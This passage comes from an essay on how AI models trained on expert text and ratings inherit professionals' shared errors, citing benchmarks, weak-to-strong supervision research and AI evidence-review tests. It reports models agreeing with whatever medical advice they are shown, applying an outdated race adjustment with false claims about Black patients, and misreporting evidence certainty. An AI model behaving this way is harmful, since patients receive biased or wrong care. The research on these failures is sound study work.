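| Llama-3.1-70B (Meta) | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba, small) | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14, missed the point of a revision only 2% of the time, but 22.1% of its answers were incomplete. At least 13.7% of its answers (91.6 − 77.9), or about three fifths of the incomplete ones, were incomplete but still clinically correct.

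When a model's answer is incomplete, it has often left out a detail rather than repeated the old advice. Zeng and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B most closely. About 41% of its answers were incomplete, but only 5.9% kept advice that the new guideline had superseded. Common faults included omitting a condition and overstating or understating the strength of a recommendation. The model also did worse when the new recommendation was long, which is consistent with dropping details. Telling it to prioritize the new evidence cut the share of answers with outdated advice to 4.3% but hardly changed the share that were complete.

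Two surgeons reviewed 300 of the answers and judged 144 incomplete, including 61 that were clinically wrong. The sample overrepresented some kinds of revision, so these proportions may not apply to the whole test. GPT-5 helped find and verify the revisions and also graded the answers, so an error by the model could have affected every stage. The surgeons agreed with its grades 85% to 99% of the time, depending on the question.

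After a medical reversal, a guideline committee may withdraw a recommendation without replacing it. Qwen3-4B fully incorporated 72% of such removals, compared with 41% of revisions that replaced one piece of advice with another. So even a small model can often drop withdrawn advice if someone gives it the new guideline.

### Answering from memory

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a test of 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between guideline editions. Each question offers the current answer, the outdated answer, two answers that were never right and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current answer 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. Small models chose the outdated answer more often, up to 27% of the time.

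The researchers then changed the year in each question so that the older guideline's answer was correct. The models' accuracy fell to between a quarter and just over half of what it had been for current guidance. For most of these questions, the better models had learned the newer answer and tended to give it even when the question asked about the past. This is evidence against the worry that models that imitate practitioners will favor old advice over new because it has been in print longer.

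Accuracy was lower for more recent guidelines, declining gradually from year to year with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text because fewer people have had time to cite them. A patient whose recommended treatment changed last year is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer than one whose recommended treatment changed ten years ago.

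The models were also poor at matching advice to dates. Guan and colleagues took guidelines with one old and one new version and asked models whether they agreed with each version's advice for each year from 2000 to 2026. An accurate model would switch from the old advice to the new in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did this in about 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers changed from year to year with no sensible pattern. Adding dates to an AI's training records may therefore not be enough to keep old and new practice apart.

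Search tools had mixed results as a remedy for outdated knowledge. One set of tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance by 5.6 percentage points, and another lowered it by about 3. In one failure the researchers examined, the model retrieved the right guideline along with other documents that may have conflicted with it, then answered incorrectly.

### Earlier tests of outdated knowledge

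An earlier test gave less favourable results. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built MedChangeQA, a set of 512 questions whose answers changed between successive versions of Cochrane reviews, for example from "not enough information" to "supported". They asked eight models, released between 2023 and January 2025, whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated answer in 32.0% to 40.6% of cases.

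With three possible answers, a model guessing at random would give the outdated one about 33% of the time. The result therefore shows that these models did badly on the questions, but is weak evidence that they had memorised the old answers. Six of the eight models matched the old answers better than the new ones, though by less than five points on a standard 0-to-100 accuracy measure. Adding the first result from a search of medical papers raised the scores of all five models tested this way by 3 to 16 points.

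Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o accepted current advice 90% of the time but rejected outdated advice only 39.5% of the time. The researchers created the outdated advice by altering current HIV and diabetes guidelines, so the model was unlikely to have learned it from old documents. The result probably reflects the model's readiness to agree with whatever advice it was shown more than its memory. The model would also have tended to agree with a doctor who asked it to confirm an old habit.

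### Why old claims remain common in text

Unlike most developers, the makers of OLMo 2, one of the eight models in the MedChangeQA study, publish their training data. Vladika and colleagues searched it for the title of each Cochrane review in their collection. The earliest reviews generally appeared most often, because websites and later papers had had more time to mention them. A model learns frequently repeated statements more thoroughly, and mentions of a review remain after a new edition contradicts it.

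Many of the later mentions also present the old claim as true. In *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007) examined three claims from widely cited observational studies that randomized trials later contradicted. One was that vitamin E prevents heart disease. In 2005, five years after a large trial found no benefit, half of the papers citing the original vitamin E studies were still favourable to the claim. The other two claims were that beta-carotene prevents cancer and that estrogen prevents Alzheimer's disease. In 2006, about 62% of the papers citing the original study for each claim were still favourable.

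Papers that also cited the contradicting trial were less favourable to the original claim, which suggests that many researchers had overlooked the trial. Others knew about it and defended the claim, for instance by arguing that the trial had tested the wrong patients. Tatsioni and colleagues chose only three claims, all from famous studies, so less prominent claims may fade faster. But a model trained on the medical literature of 2006 would have been trained on more support than criticism from papers that cited the estrogen study, years after the Women's Health Initiative had reported its results.

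### Race in the kidney formula

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter the blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, together with the patient's age and sex. According to Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms*, the two most widely used formulas also raised the estimate for Black patients. A new version without race replaced one of them in 2021. The older version, from 2009, worked like this:

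estimate = (a figure based on creatinine, age and sex) × 1.159 if the patient is Black

Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease when the estimate stays below 60 for three months. An estimate of 55 is below that threshold, but the adjustment would raise it to 64 (55 × 1.159) for a Black patient, who might then wait longer for a diagnosis and treatment.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked four chatbots nine questions about race and medicine, five times each. All four gave race-based answers to some of the questions about kidneys and lungs. Some answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 made false claims about Black people's muscle mass to justify adjusting estimates of kidney function for race. All four chatbots also described nonexistent racial differences in skin thickness. They did better on more notorious claims, and all correctly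 denied that white people have larger brains.

Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have corrected the models on sensitive subjects. After the initial training on text, developers usually have people grade a model's answers, then train the model on those grades. Almost any grader would object to a claim about brain size, but only someone who had followed the change in kidney medicine would object to a multiplier of 1.159. If this explanation is right, human feedback removes the errors that graders can recognise.

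Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the kidney adjustment without asking models which formula they would use. They invented 20,000 patients with random values for creatinine, age, sex and race, and asked three models to estimate each patient's kidney function. Then they fitted the standard formula to the answers to find the multiplier for Black patients that best matched each model's behaviour:

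| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| 2009 formula | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |
| 2021 formula | none |

GPT-4 reproduced the old adjustment almost exactly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet exaggerated it. Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly eliminated it, so a model can learn from medical text without inheriting this error. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

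Other retests are more encouraging but measure different things. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* put Omiye's questions to Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. Its answers on lung capacity contained no inappropriate race-based content, but some of the other faults remained. Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM RaceBasedMed* tests whether a model can detect harmful race-based reasoning in a medical answer. The site lists the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. But a model that can detect the old race adjustment in someone else's answer may still apply it when estimating a patient's kidney function.

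Progress on pain treatment seems clearer. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier audits, in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different treatment for patients of different races and genders. In a later test with 40 real hospital cases, GPT-4 and Gemini gave pain ratings and opioid recommendations that did not depend on race or sex. According to the review, all these audits stated the patient's race and sex, which may have made the models respond more cautiously. But Han and colleagues also stated each patient's race, and two of the three models they tested still adjusted for it.

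### Expert standards as training signals

Professional beliefs can reach a model through grading as well as through its training text. Developers use professionals' standards to grade answers, and they can use any automatic grade as a reward in training.

The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. For 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians listed what a good reply should and should not contain. Each item is worth −10 to 10 points, and a grading model checks which items a reply satisfies. A reply can earn points for good habits that a multiple-choice exam would miss, such as asking about symptoms before giving advice. But Guan and colleagues include HealthBench among tests that mostly treat medical knowledge as fixed.

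Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, turned a professional rating scale into a reward for an AI therapist. Supervisors use the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale to judge how skilfully a therapist delivers cognitive behavioural therapy. It scores 11 skills from 0 to 6, including setting an agenda, collaborating with the patient and assigning homework. The researchers gave a language model the scale and had it rate whole conversations. Each conversation earned

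reward = Σ wᵢ × (score on skill i / 6) − Σ λⱼ × (1 if safety fault j occurred, otherwise 0)

The weights wᵢ set how much each skill counts, and the λⱼ set the penalties for four faults, such as failing to respond to a crisis. The reward is a form of expert approval in which a model takes the expert's place, and it does not depend on whether a patient recovers.

Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was trained through practice on simulated patients. A later version of *TherapyGym* (2026) reports that clinicians who did not know which conversations came from the trained model gave it an average skill score of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.15 before training. The average rate of safety faults fell from 0.38 to 0.20. Before training, the model mostly offered general sympathy. Afterwards, it identified patients' negative thoughts and planned next steps with them. Results were similar with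 other grading models and other simulated patients, so the gains did not come merely from fitting one grader's scoring.

The reward left out two of the 11 skills, guided discovery and the application of therapy techniques, because the human raters disagreed too much about them. Leaving them out is a sensible way to remove unreliable scores, but it cannot remove a shared error, because experts who all make the same mistake agree with each other.

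It is also uncertain how much a higher score helps patients. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* followed 85 patients of 29 therapists in Stockholm. The patients improved considerably, but their improvement was not associated with their therapists' competence or adherence to the method. The study was small, and 76% of the therapists passed the competence threshold, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit of skill. Still, it does not support using the score as a substitute for measuring recovery.

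Cognitive behavioural therapy is at least supported by good trials. In 1990, a similar scale for psychological debriefing would have given therapists high marks for drawing out a survivor's fear and anger in the first days after an accident. An AI therapist trained on that scale would have become very good at debriefing, but its patients would have been no better off.

### Therabot's early versions

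Early versions of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, imitated the conversations they were trained on. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, described these versions to MIT Technology Review in 2025. His team first trained a model on online conversations about mental health. When a user said they were depressed, it replied that it was depressed too. The team then used transcripts of therapy sessions. The resulting model often said "hmm-hmm" and "go on", and told users that their problems came from their relationship with their mother.

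The researchers discarded both versions and wrote their own example conversations, based on cognitive behavioural therapy. In a randomized trial, people who used the resulting chatbot, Therabot, improved more than people on a waiting list. Because the comparison group received no treatment, the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the new examples.

Jacobson's account is an anecdote, but it shows how much the outcome depended on the team's judgment. They recognised the replies as clichés and changed the training data. A team that believed most adult distress starts with the mother might have considered the second version a success.

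### Errors that experts still hold

A model's error is easier to detect when experts have already abandoned it. When GPT-4 raised its estimate of a Black patient's kidney function because of race, researchers could mark the answer wrong because the profession had dropped that adjustment from its formula. If the profession had kept the adjustment, the same answer would have counted as correct.

The peanut advice shows how badly such a test could mislead. If ChronoEvo had existed in 2000, when the new guidance was to withhold peanuts from babies, a model that suggested feeding them peanuts would have failed, and one that fully incorporated the guidance would have received top marks.

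High scores on ChronoEvo or HealthBench therefore show that a model's answers are up to date with the profession's beliefs, but not how many of those beliefs are wrong. An answer key written by experts will contain any mistake that nearly all of them share.

MedChangeQA is a partial exception because its answers come from systematic reviews, which can contradict common practice. On a test based on the 1983 review of heart-rhythm drugs, a model would have lost points for claiming that the drugs had been shown to save lives, even though many cardiologists still prescribed them at the time. Such a test depends on someone having run the trials and combined their results, work that language models can now help with.

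Researchers could look for inherited errors of this kind by training a model only on text from before a reversal. For example, they could train a model on text from no later than 1988, ask it about heart-rhythm drugs, and grade its answers against CAST's results from the following year. They could also check whether the answers merely repeated the cardiologists' advice or mentioned that no trial had shown a survival benefit.

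## What the cases share, and when an imitator can do better than its teachers

A language model learns from many people, and a model that imitates a group can sometimes outperform every member. Whether that would help in medicine, therapy or teaching depends on how many practitioners make the same mistake. The table compares nine practices by why people believed in them and how the error was discovered.

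| Practice | Why practitioners believed in it | What they could see | What exposed the error | Did the evidence already exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm drugs after heart attacks | Extra heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them | Steadier heart recordings | A randomized trial that counted deaths | Partly: a 1983 review had found no survival benefit |
| Hormones to protect the heart | Hormone users had fewer heart attacks in large studies | Relief of hot flashes | Randomized trials | Only in data that researchers had misread |
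| Putting babies to sleep on their fronts | Fear of choking, and hospital routine | Babies who slept longer and nearly always lived | Comparisons of babies who died with healthy ones | Yes, from the early 1970s |
| Withholding peanuts | A theory that late exposure prevents allergy | Very little | A randomized trial | No |
| Debriefing after trauma | A theory that early talk prevents lasting distress | Grateful clients who mostly recovered | Randomized trials | No |
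| Mentoring boys at risk | Faith in adult friendship | Boys who liked their counsellors | Comparison with matched boys | No: the programme was its own test |
| Facilitated communication | The messages made sense | Fluent typing | Showing the helper a different picture | No, but the test was quick |
| Therapy to recover memories | A theory of repression | Memories that emerged in therapy | Experiments with invented events | No, but the experiments took only weeks |
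| Guessing words from context | Children's mistakes followed the cues | Correct reading of predictable books | Timed reading experiments | Yes, from about 1980 |

### The missing comparison

Most of what practitioners saw was real, but it rarely included the comparison that would have exposed the error. That comparison was harder to make in some cases than in others. Anyone could have tested facilitated communication in an afternoon, while testing the peanut advice required a trial that followed children to the age of five. Researchers had already published useful comparisons for front sleeping and guessing words from context, but most of the people giving the advice did not use them. For hormone therapy, the published comparisons were themselves misleading.

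### Why experience did not correct the errors

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had spent their careers on opposite sides of the argument over expert intuition. Kahneman studied errors of judgment, while Klein studied fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain reliable signs of what will happen next, and the person must have had a proper chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

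A fire commander meets both conditions, since a fire spreads or dies down within minutes. So did a group of nurses in newborn intensive care, who could spot dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. When researchers questioned them closely about particular cases, they found that the nurses were using signs not yet in the medical literature. An AI that imitated the nurses would have learned these useful signs.

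A cardiologist treating extra heartbeats met both conditions for suppressing the beats but not for preventing deaths. The recording showed within days whether a drug had worked on the beats, so cardiologists could become very good at suppressing them. The extra deaths were too few and came too late for any one doctor to notice. Lecture slides from UC Irvine call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and list physicians among the professions that show it. The same split appears in most of the table. Debriefers had plenty of practice at drawing out feelings, and recovered-memory therapists at eliciting memories, and both could see at once whether they had succeeded.

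An expert's confidence does not indicate which kind of task the expert is doing. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate.

Experienced doctors often perform worse than newer ones, which suggests that practice doesn't correct the errors. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) systematically reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with age or years in practice. Performance fell with experience on every measure in 32 of them and rose on every measure in only one. All twelve studies of medical knowledge found that older doctors knew less. In one, a survey of 1,211 doctors, those under 40 were more likely to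 believe in heart attack treatments that trials had shown to work and less likely to believe in disproved ones such as preventive lidocaine.

Most of these studies scored doctors against current standards, so a doctor who ignored a mistaken guideline would have scored lower. Only seven looked at what happened to patients. The best of those, with 39,007 heart attack patients, found that mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had graduated, though the margin of error just reaches zero. The studies also cannot separate the effect of ageing from that of having trained in an earlier period. But either explanation counts against the idea that years of seeing patients had corrected what doctors learned at medical school.

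Therapists show a similar pattern. In *Do Psychotherapists Improve with Time and Experience?* (2016), Simon Goldberg and colleagues followed 170 therapists who treated 6,591 patients. As the therapists gained experience, their patients' average improvement shrank very slightly, although some individual therapists got better. However, fewer patients dropped out early. A therapist notices when a patient stops coming, but can't tell that a patient recovered a little less than they might have. A developer would therefore have little reason to expect a better model from giving senior practitioners' demonstrations more weight.

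### Copying a person without the slips

An imitator can still improve on the people it copies by being more consistent than they are. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He had 861 patients whose diagnoses were known independently. For each clinician, he fitted a formula to predict their judgments from the 11 test scores, then applied it to new patients. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied.

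The formulas did better than the clinicians because a formula always gives the same answer for the same test results, while a clinician who sees them twice may judge them differently. The formulas contained no information about the right answers, so if a clinician consistently gave one score too much weight, the formula would do the same.

### What the theorem proves

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work out when a model that learns from many experts can outperform the best of them. They imagine k experts, each of whom is equally likely to have answered any given question. With unlimited data, a model trained to predict the answers learns the average of the experts' probabilities:

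f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y | x) + f₂(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)]

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and fᵢ is the probability that expert i gives that answer. If the model answers by drawing at random from this mixture, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. If three doctors choose the right treatment 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the model chooses it 70% of the time.

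The result changes if the model favours common answers, which developers control with a setting called temperature (T). The model usually raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 it reproduces the mixture, and as T approaches 0 it always gives the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same limit. They prove that some low temperature lets the model beat its best expert if, and only if, always giving the most common answer scores higher than the best expert does.

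Suppose eleven advisers each choose the right treatment 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least six of them are right is

Σ (j = 6 to 11) C(11, j) × 0.7ʲ × 0.3¹¹⁻ʲ ≈ 0.92

where C(11, j) is the number of ways to pick j advisers from eleven. A model that gave the majority's answer would be right about 92% of the time, far more often than any of the people it learned from.

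Now suppose that 90% of doctors prescribe a harmful drug and the other 10% withhold it. An exact copy prescribes it to 900 of every 1,000 patients. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares the probabilities and rescales them:

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 98.8%

It now prescribes the drug to 988 patients in 1,000. The setting that removes scattered mistakes makes a common mistake nearly universal.

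Real professions make both kinds of mistake. Suppose a textbook error leads all eleven advisers to the wrong answer on 20% of questions, and each is independently right on 87.5% of the rest. Each adviser is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is now right on only about 80% of questions. Consulting more advisers would not raise that above 80%, because they would all repeat the textbook's error.

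### Chess players rated 1000

Zhang and colleagues tested the theorem on chess, where ratings measure skill well. They trained small language models on games from the website Lichess in which both players were below a chosen rating. The training text gave the moves and the final result, but no board, rules or ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels.

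At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The gain came mostly from a few positions in each game. Averaged over all moves, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points for the model trained on players up to 1000. Weak players often play sensibly until they make a serious blunder, and they blunder in different ways, so the most common move tends to be a sound one.

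The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because its training data were less varied. They measured how widely players' moves differed in common positions and found less variety among the stronger players. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but the difference between a 1500-rated and a 2000-rated player is in what they understand. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. The two successful models ended at about the same level, so 1500 may also be close to the best a model of this size can do without seeing the board.

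Low temperature did not remove the weak players' shared misunderstandings either. The 1000-rated model chose Stockfish's preferred move about 30% of the time, up from 23%. Some of its other moves were probably nearly as good, but on many turns the players' most common choice was not the best move. Zhang and colleagues say the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the experts it learned from.

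### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared mistake

A developer might try to do better than a simple majority by working out which demonstrators to trust. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this using only a record of who did what, without any record of results. Their method learns a best course of action and each person's skill in each kind of situation at the same time, and it can outperform the best demonstrator. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 tests, which included robot control and chess endgames.

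The method treats an unskilled demonstrator as someone who mixes the best action with random ones. That describes a clumsy robot operator well. But when most of a profession makes the same error, the common practice looks like the best action and the few who reject it look random. A doctor among the 10% who withheld the harmful drug would probably get a low skill score for that decision.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a more general limit for models that learn from several imperfect supervisors. Suppose three doctors estimate that a drug saves 8, 10 and 15 lives per 1,000 patients. Their errors are small if it really saves 10 and large if it really causes 20 extra deaths, but their estimates and disagreements are the same in both situations. No analysis of the estimates alone can distinguish the two, however many more cases the doctors judge.

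Some labels known to be correct would break the tie, and for a drug those labels would have to come from patients. Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how much the supervisors' answers leave undetermined, so it can be modest even for a large model. Their proofs cover a simple class of learners that respond linearly to the labels, which does not include fully trained language models. The point about the three doctors, however, holds for any learner that has only their estimates.

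### Selecting an expert and combining what experts know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe majority voting as one of three ways an imitator can surpass its sources. The other two are answering each question as the relevant specialist would and combining facts known to different experts. They tested all three by inventing a world of fictional people and places, giving simulated experts partly false beliefs about it, and training language models on what the experts wrote.

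Voting worked well when the false beliefs were scattered. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right. The correct answer could win without a majority because the wrong votes were split among many alternatives. A choice between prescribing a drug and withholding it has only one wrong answer, so the correct one needs a majority.

Selecting the right expert can work even when most people are wrong, provided that those who know a subject write about it more than those who don't. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can beat both only if

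average of [(score of a − score of b) × (share of text from a − share of text from b)] > 0

where the average runs over all the questions. In their experiments, experts who each knew 1% of the facts could together produce a nearly perfect model, as long as there were enough of them and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

This condition is reasonable for law or cryptography, but it fails when the people who write most about a practice are those who believe in it. Debriefers wrote manuals and ran courses on debriefing, while people who doubted it had less reason to write about it. A model that learned to follow the apparent specialists would have reproduced the debriefers' views.

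Combining knowledge was the hardest of the three. A model had to answer questions that needed one fact from each of two experts, such as the birthplace of a certain person's employer. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. The model had a billion parameters, and current models are far more capable. Combining knowledge could have helped with facilitated communication. Psychologists knew that people make small movements without noticing, and helpers knew that they held the client's hand. A model that connected these facts might have suggested hiding the picture from the helper.

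### Strong students with weak teachers

A capable model may also reject its teachers' mistakes because it already knows better. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They scored the result as

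gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. An extra training term that rewarded the student for sticking to its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the task closest to judging professional advice.

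How much the student improved on its teacher depended heavily on the kind of mistakes the teacher made. In one test, Burns and colleagues compared teachers that were equally accurate but made different patterns of errors. When they flipped correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels, but when the errors followed a rule the student could easily reproduce, it hardly improved on the teacher. In another test, they added the teacher's opinion to every question, so that the student could imitate the teacher just by repeating it. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the extra training term, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

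A model trained on the medical literature is probably closer to that last student than to the others, because it can predict very well what a doctor would say. Burns and colleagues similarly worry that future models may be much better at imitating humans than their students were at imitating small models. In their ordinary tests, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, which is encouraging, but those students had been trained on a great deal of text by people who knew the right answers. A model trained on the cardiology of 1985 would have encountered the same mistake in both its training text and its teachers' labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses this situation mathematically and finds that mixing two biased sources generally does not recover the truth.

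*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) shows that a student model can fail to improve on its teacher, even with unlimited labels, if a minority group makes up a different share of the teacher's data than of the student's. A hospital could easily create this problem by using labels from a model trained mostly on men to train another model for a patient population that is half women. Liu and colleagues reduced the damage by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, but this would be risky where the student is confidently wrong.

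Wen, Qiu and colleagues report the most striking gain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave nine Claude agents the problem, along with two small models and a set of chat preferences. Two people had spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, results improved by half a point, which could have been chance.

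The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see how they scored against the correct labels. That is a good way to find training methods when someone has the correct labels, but in 1985 nobody had them for rhythm drugs.

### Who disagreed at the time

In several of the cases, some people already had the right answer. American cardiologists were about evenly split over rhythm drugs for patients like those in CAST, so a low-temperature copy would have chosen whichever side was slightly larger in its data. British baby books also gave conflicting advice about sleeping position. A model would have had plenty of correct advice to learn from, but it could not have worked out which advice to prefer by counting books.

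In the other cases, most dissenters were outside the group a developer would have copied. Experimental psychologists objected to recovered-memory therapy and to three-cueing, which teaches children to guess words from context, and they ran many of the tests of facilitated communication. A general language model would have been trained on their papers, but an imitator trained only on therapy sessions or reading lessons would not. A developer who restricts the data to experienced practitioners may therefore remove the best evidence against their methods. In 2019, 75% of American teachers of early readers taught three-cueing. If a model used the method with that probability, lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise it to 90%.

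Early critics of debriefing could say only that no randomized trial supported it, which was reason to doubt it but did not show that it failed.

In the peanut and hormone cases, even a model that weighted its sources perfectly would have found little evidence that the standard advice was wrong. Israeli parents were already feeding their babies peanuts, but nobody had shown that this prevented allergies. Before 1998, the experts who had studied hormone therapy most carefully were the ones who believed it worked.

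## Correcting expert error without rewarding the AI for outcomes

A developer can help an AI avoid the mistakes of the practitioners it imitates without rewarding it for what happens to its own patients or pupils. The AI or its overseer could review published studies, predict the results of trials that nobody has run, or think for longer before approving an action. People could also run more trials and use the results to change what the AI learns.

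### Reviewing the studies instead of copying the advice

By 1985 published studies could have told a doctor that no trial had shown a survival benefit from rhythm drugs, and that babies who slept on their fronts were more likely to die. Few doctors had put those studies together. A systematic review takes a team 67 weeks on average, according to Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*

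Language models can now do much of the work of a systematic review far faster. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compared a system called otto-SR with graduate-level researchers. In screening 32,357 search results, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the studies that belonged in the reviews and the researchers kept 81.7%, while both rejected about 98% of the rest. The system also extracted data from the studies more accurately (93.1% against 79.7%). It then redid 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, according to the study's conference abstract. It found 114 eligible studies where the original reviews had found 64, although some may have been published after those reviews. After people had checked the output, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it.

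Drawing the right conclusion from the studies is harder. Polzak and colleagues built a test called MedEvidence, in which 25 models read the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and answered 284 questions, such as whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change survival. A model could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the review's answer 62.4% of the time. The best clinician, working under time pressure, scored below 75%.

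One question was about untrained bystanders trying to revive someone whose heart has stopped. Three trials had compared continuous chest compressions with compressions interrupted for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference, and a model's answer was that the two methods did not differ. But when the reviewers pooled the trials, they found that survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%). Anyone who judged the clot-dissolving drugs of the 1970s one trial at a time could have made the same mistake.

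DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's answer, but only 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to weak studies. Telling the models to grade the evidence did not help. The gap may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers used DeepSeek V3 itself to classify whether each study agreed with the review, and it may have wrongly classified some as disagreeing.

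Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer tests let agents search the literature for themselves, and compare what happens when they can find the published review with what happens when the researchers hide it. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, give each answer a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of its statements the review supports with how many of the review's findings it covers. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, gives points for the right direction, size and certainty of the effect and deducts them for faults such as invented citations. The scales differ, so only the drop within each row means anything:

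| System | Test | Review available | Review hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | Jung and colleagues | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jung and colleagues | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Gumus | 0.880 | 0.570 |

A more recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 0.411 in Jung and colleagues' test with the review hidden. These scores are hard to interpret because nobody measured how well an independent team of human reviewers would do. Even the two doctors who checked a sample of the models' statements against the reviews agreed on only 69% of them. The drop in scores when the review is hidden is more informative, because it shows that agents are much better at reporting a review than at replacing one. An overseer who wants to correct the profession often needs a review that doesn't exist yet.

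They both overstate and understate certainty. In 18 of 20 logs that Jung and colleagues read closely, the agent combined the evidence incorrectly, for instance by overstating findings described in the review as very uncertain. In Gumus's test, 10 of 17 failed answers written without the review understated the certainty and only two overstated it. Understating the evidence would have been the safer mistake for a drug like flecainide, but would have led to avoidable deaths for a drug like streptokinase.

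An AI reviewer also has to decide when to disbelieve a study. In *MedMeta* (2026), Ha, Favre and Portet gave seven models the abstracts of real studies with every finding reversed, and all seven wrote up the false findings as true. Fabricated research can clearly mislead models, but training them to reject whatever contradicts their existing knowledge would be a mistake, because a model trained that way in 1989 would have rejected CAST. A flaw in the study is a better reason to disbelieve it, and there is some encouraging evidence that models can judge the quality of research. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that GPT-5 models judged the strength of papers on microbes and cancer much as experts did.

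### When the published evidence misleads

The lorcainide trial went unpublished for 13 years, so even someone who had read all the published literature would not have known about it. Researchers now register most large drug trials in advance, so an AI could at least list the trials that should have reported results but have not. However, the official registries can lag years behind, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *CT Open* when they tried to date the first public release of trial results.

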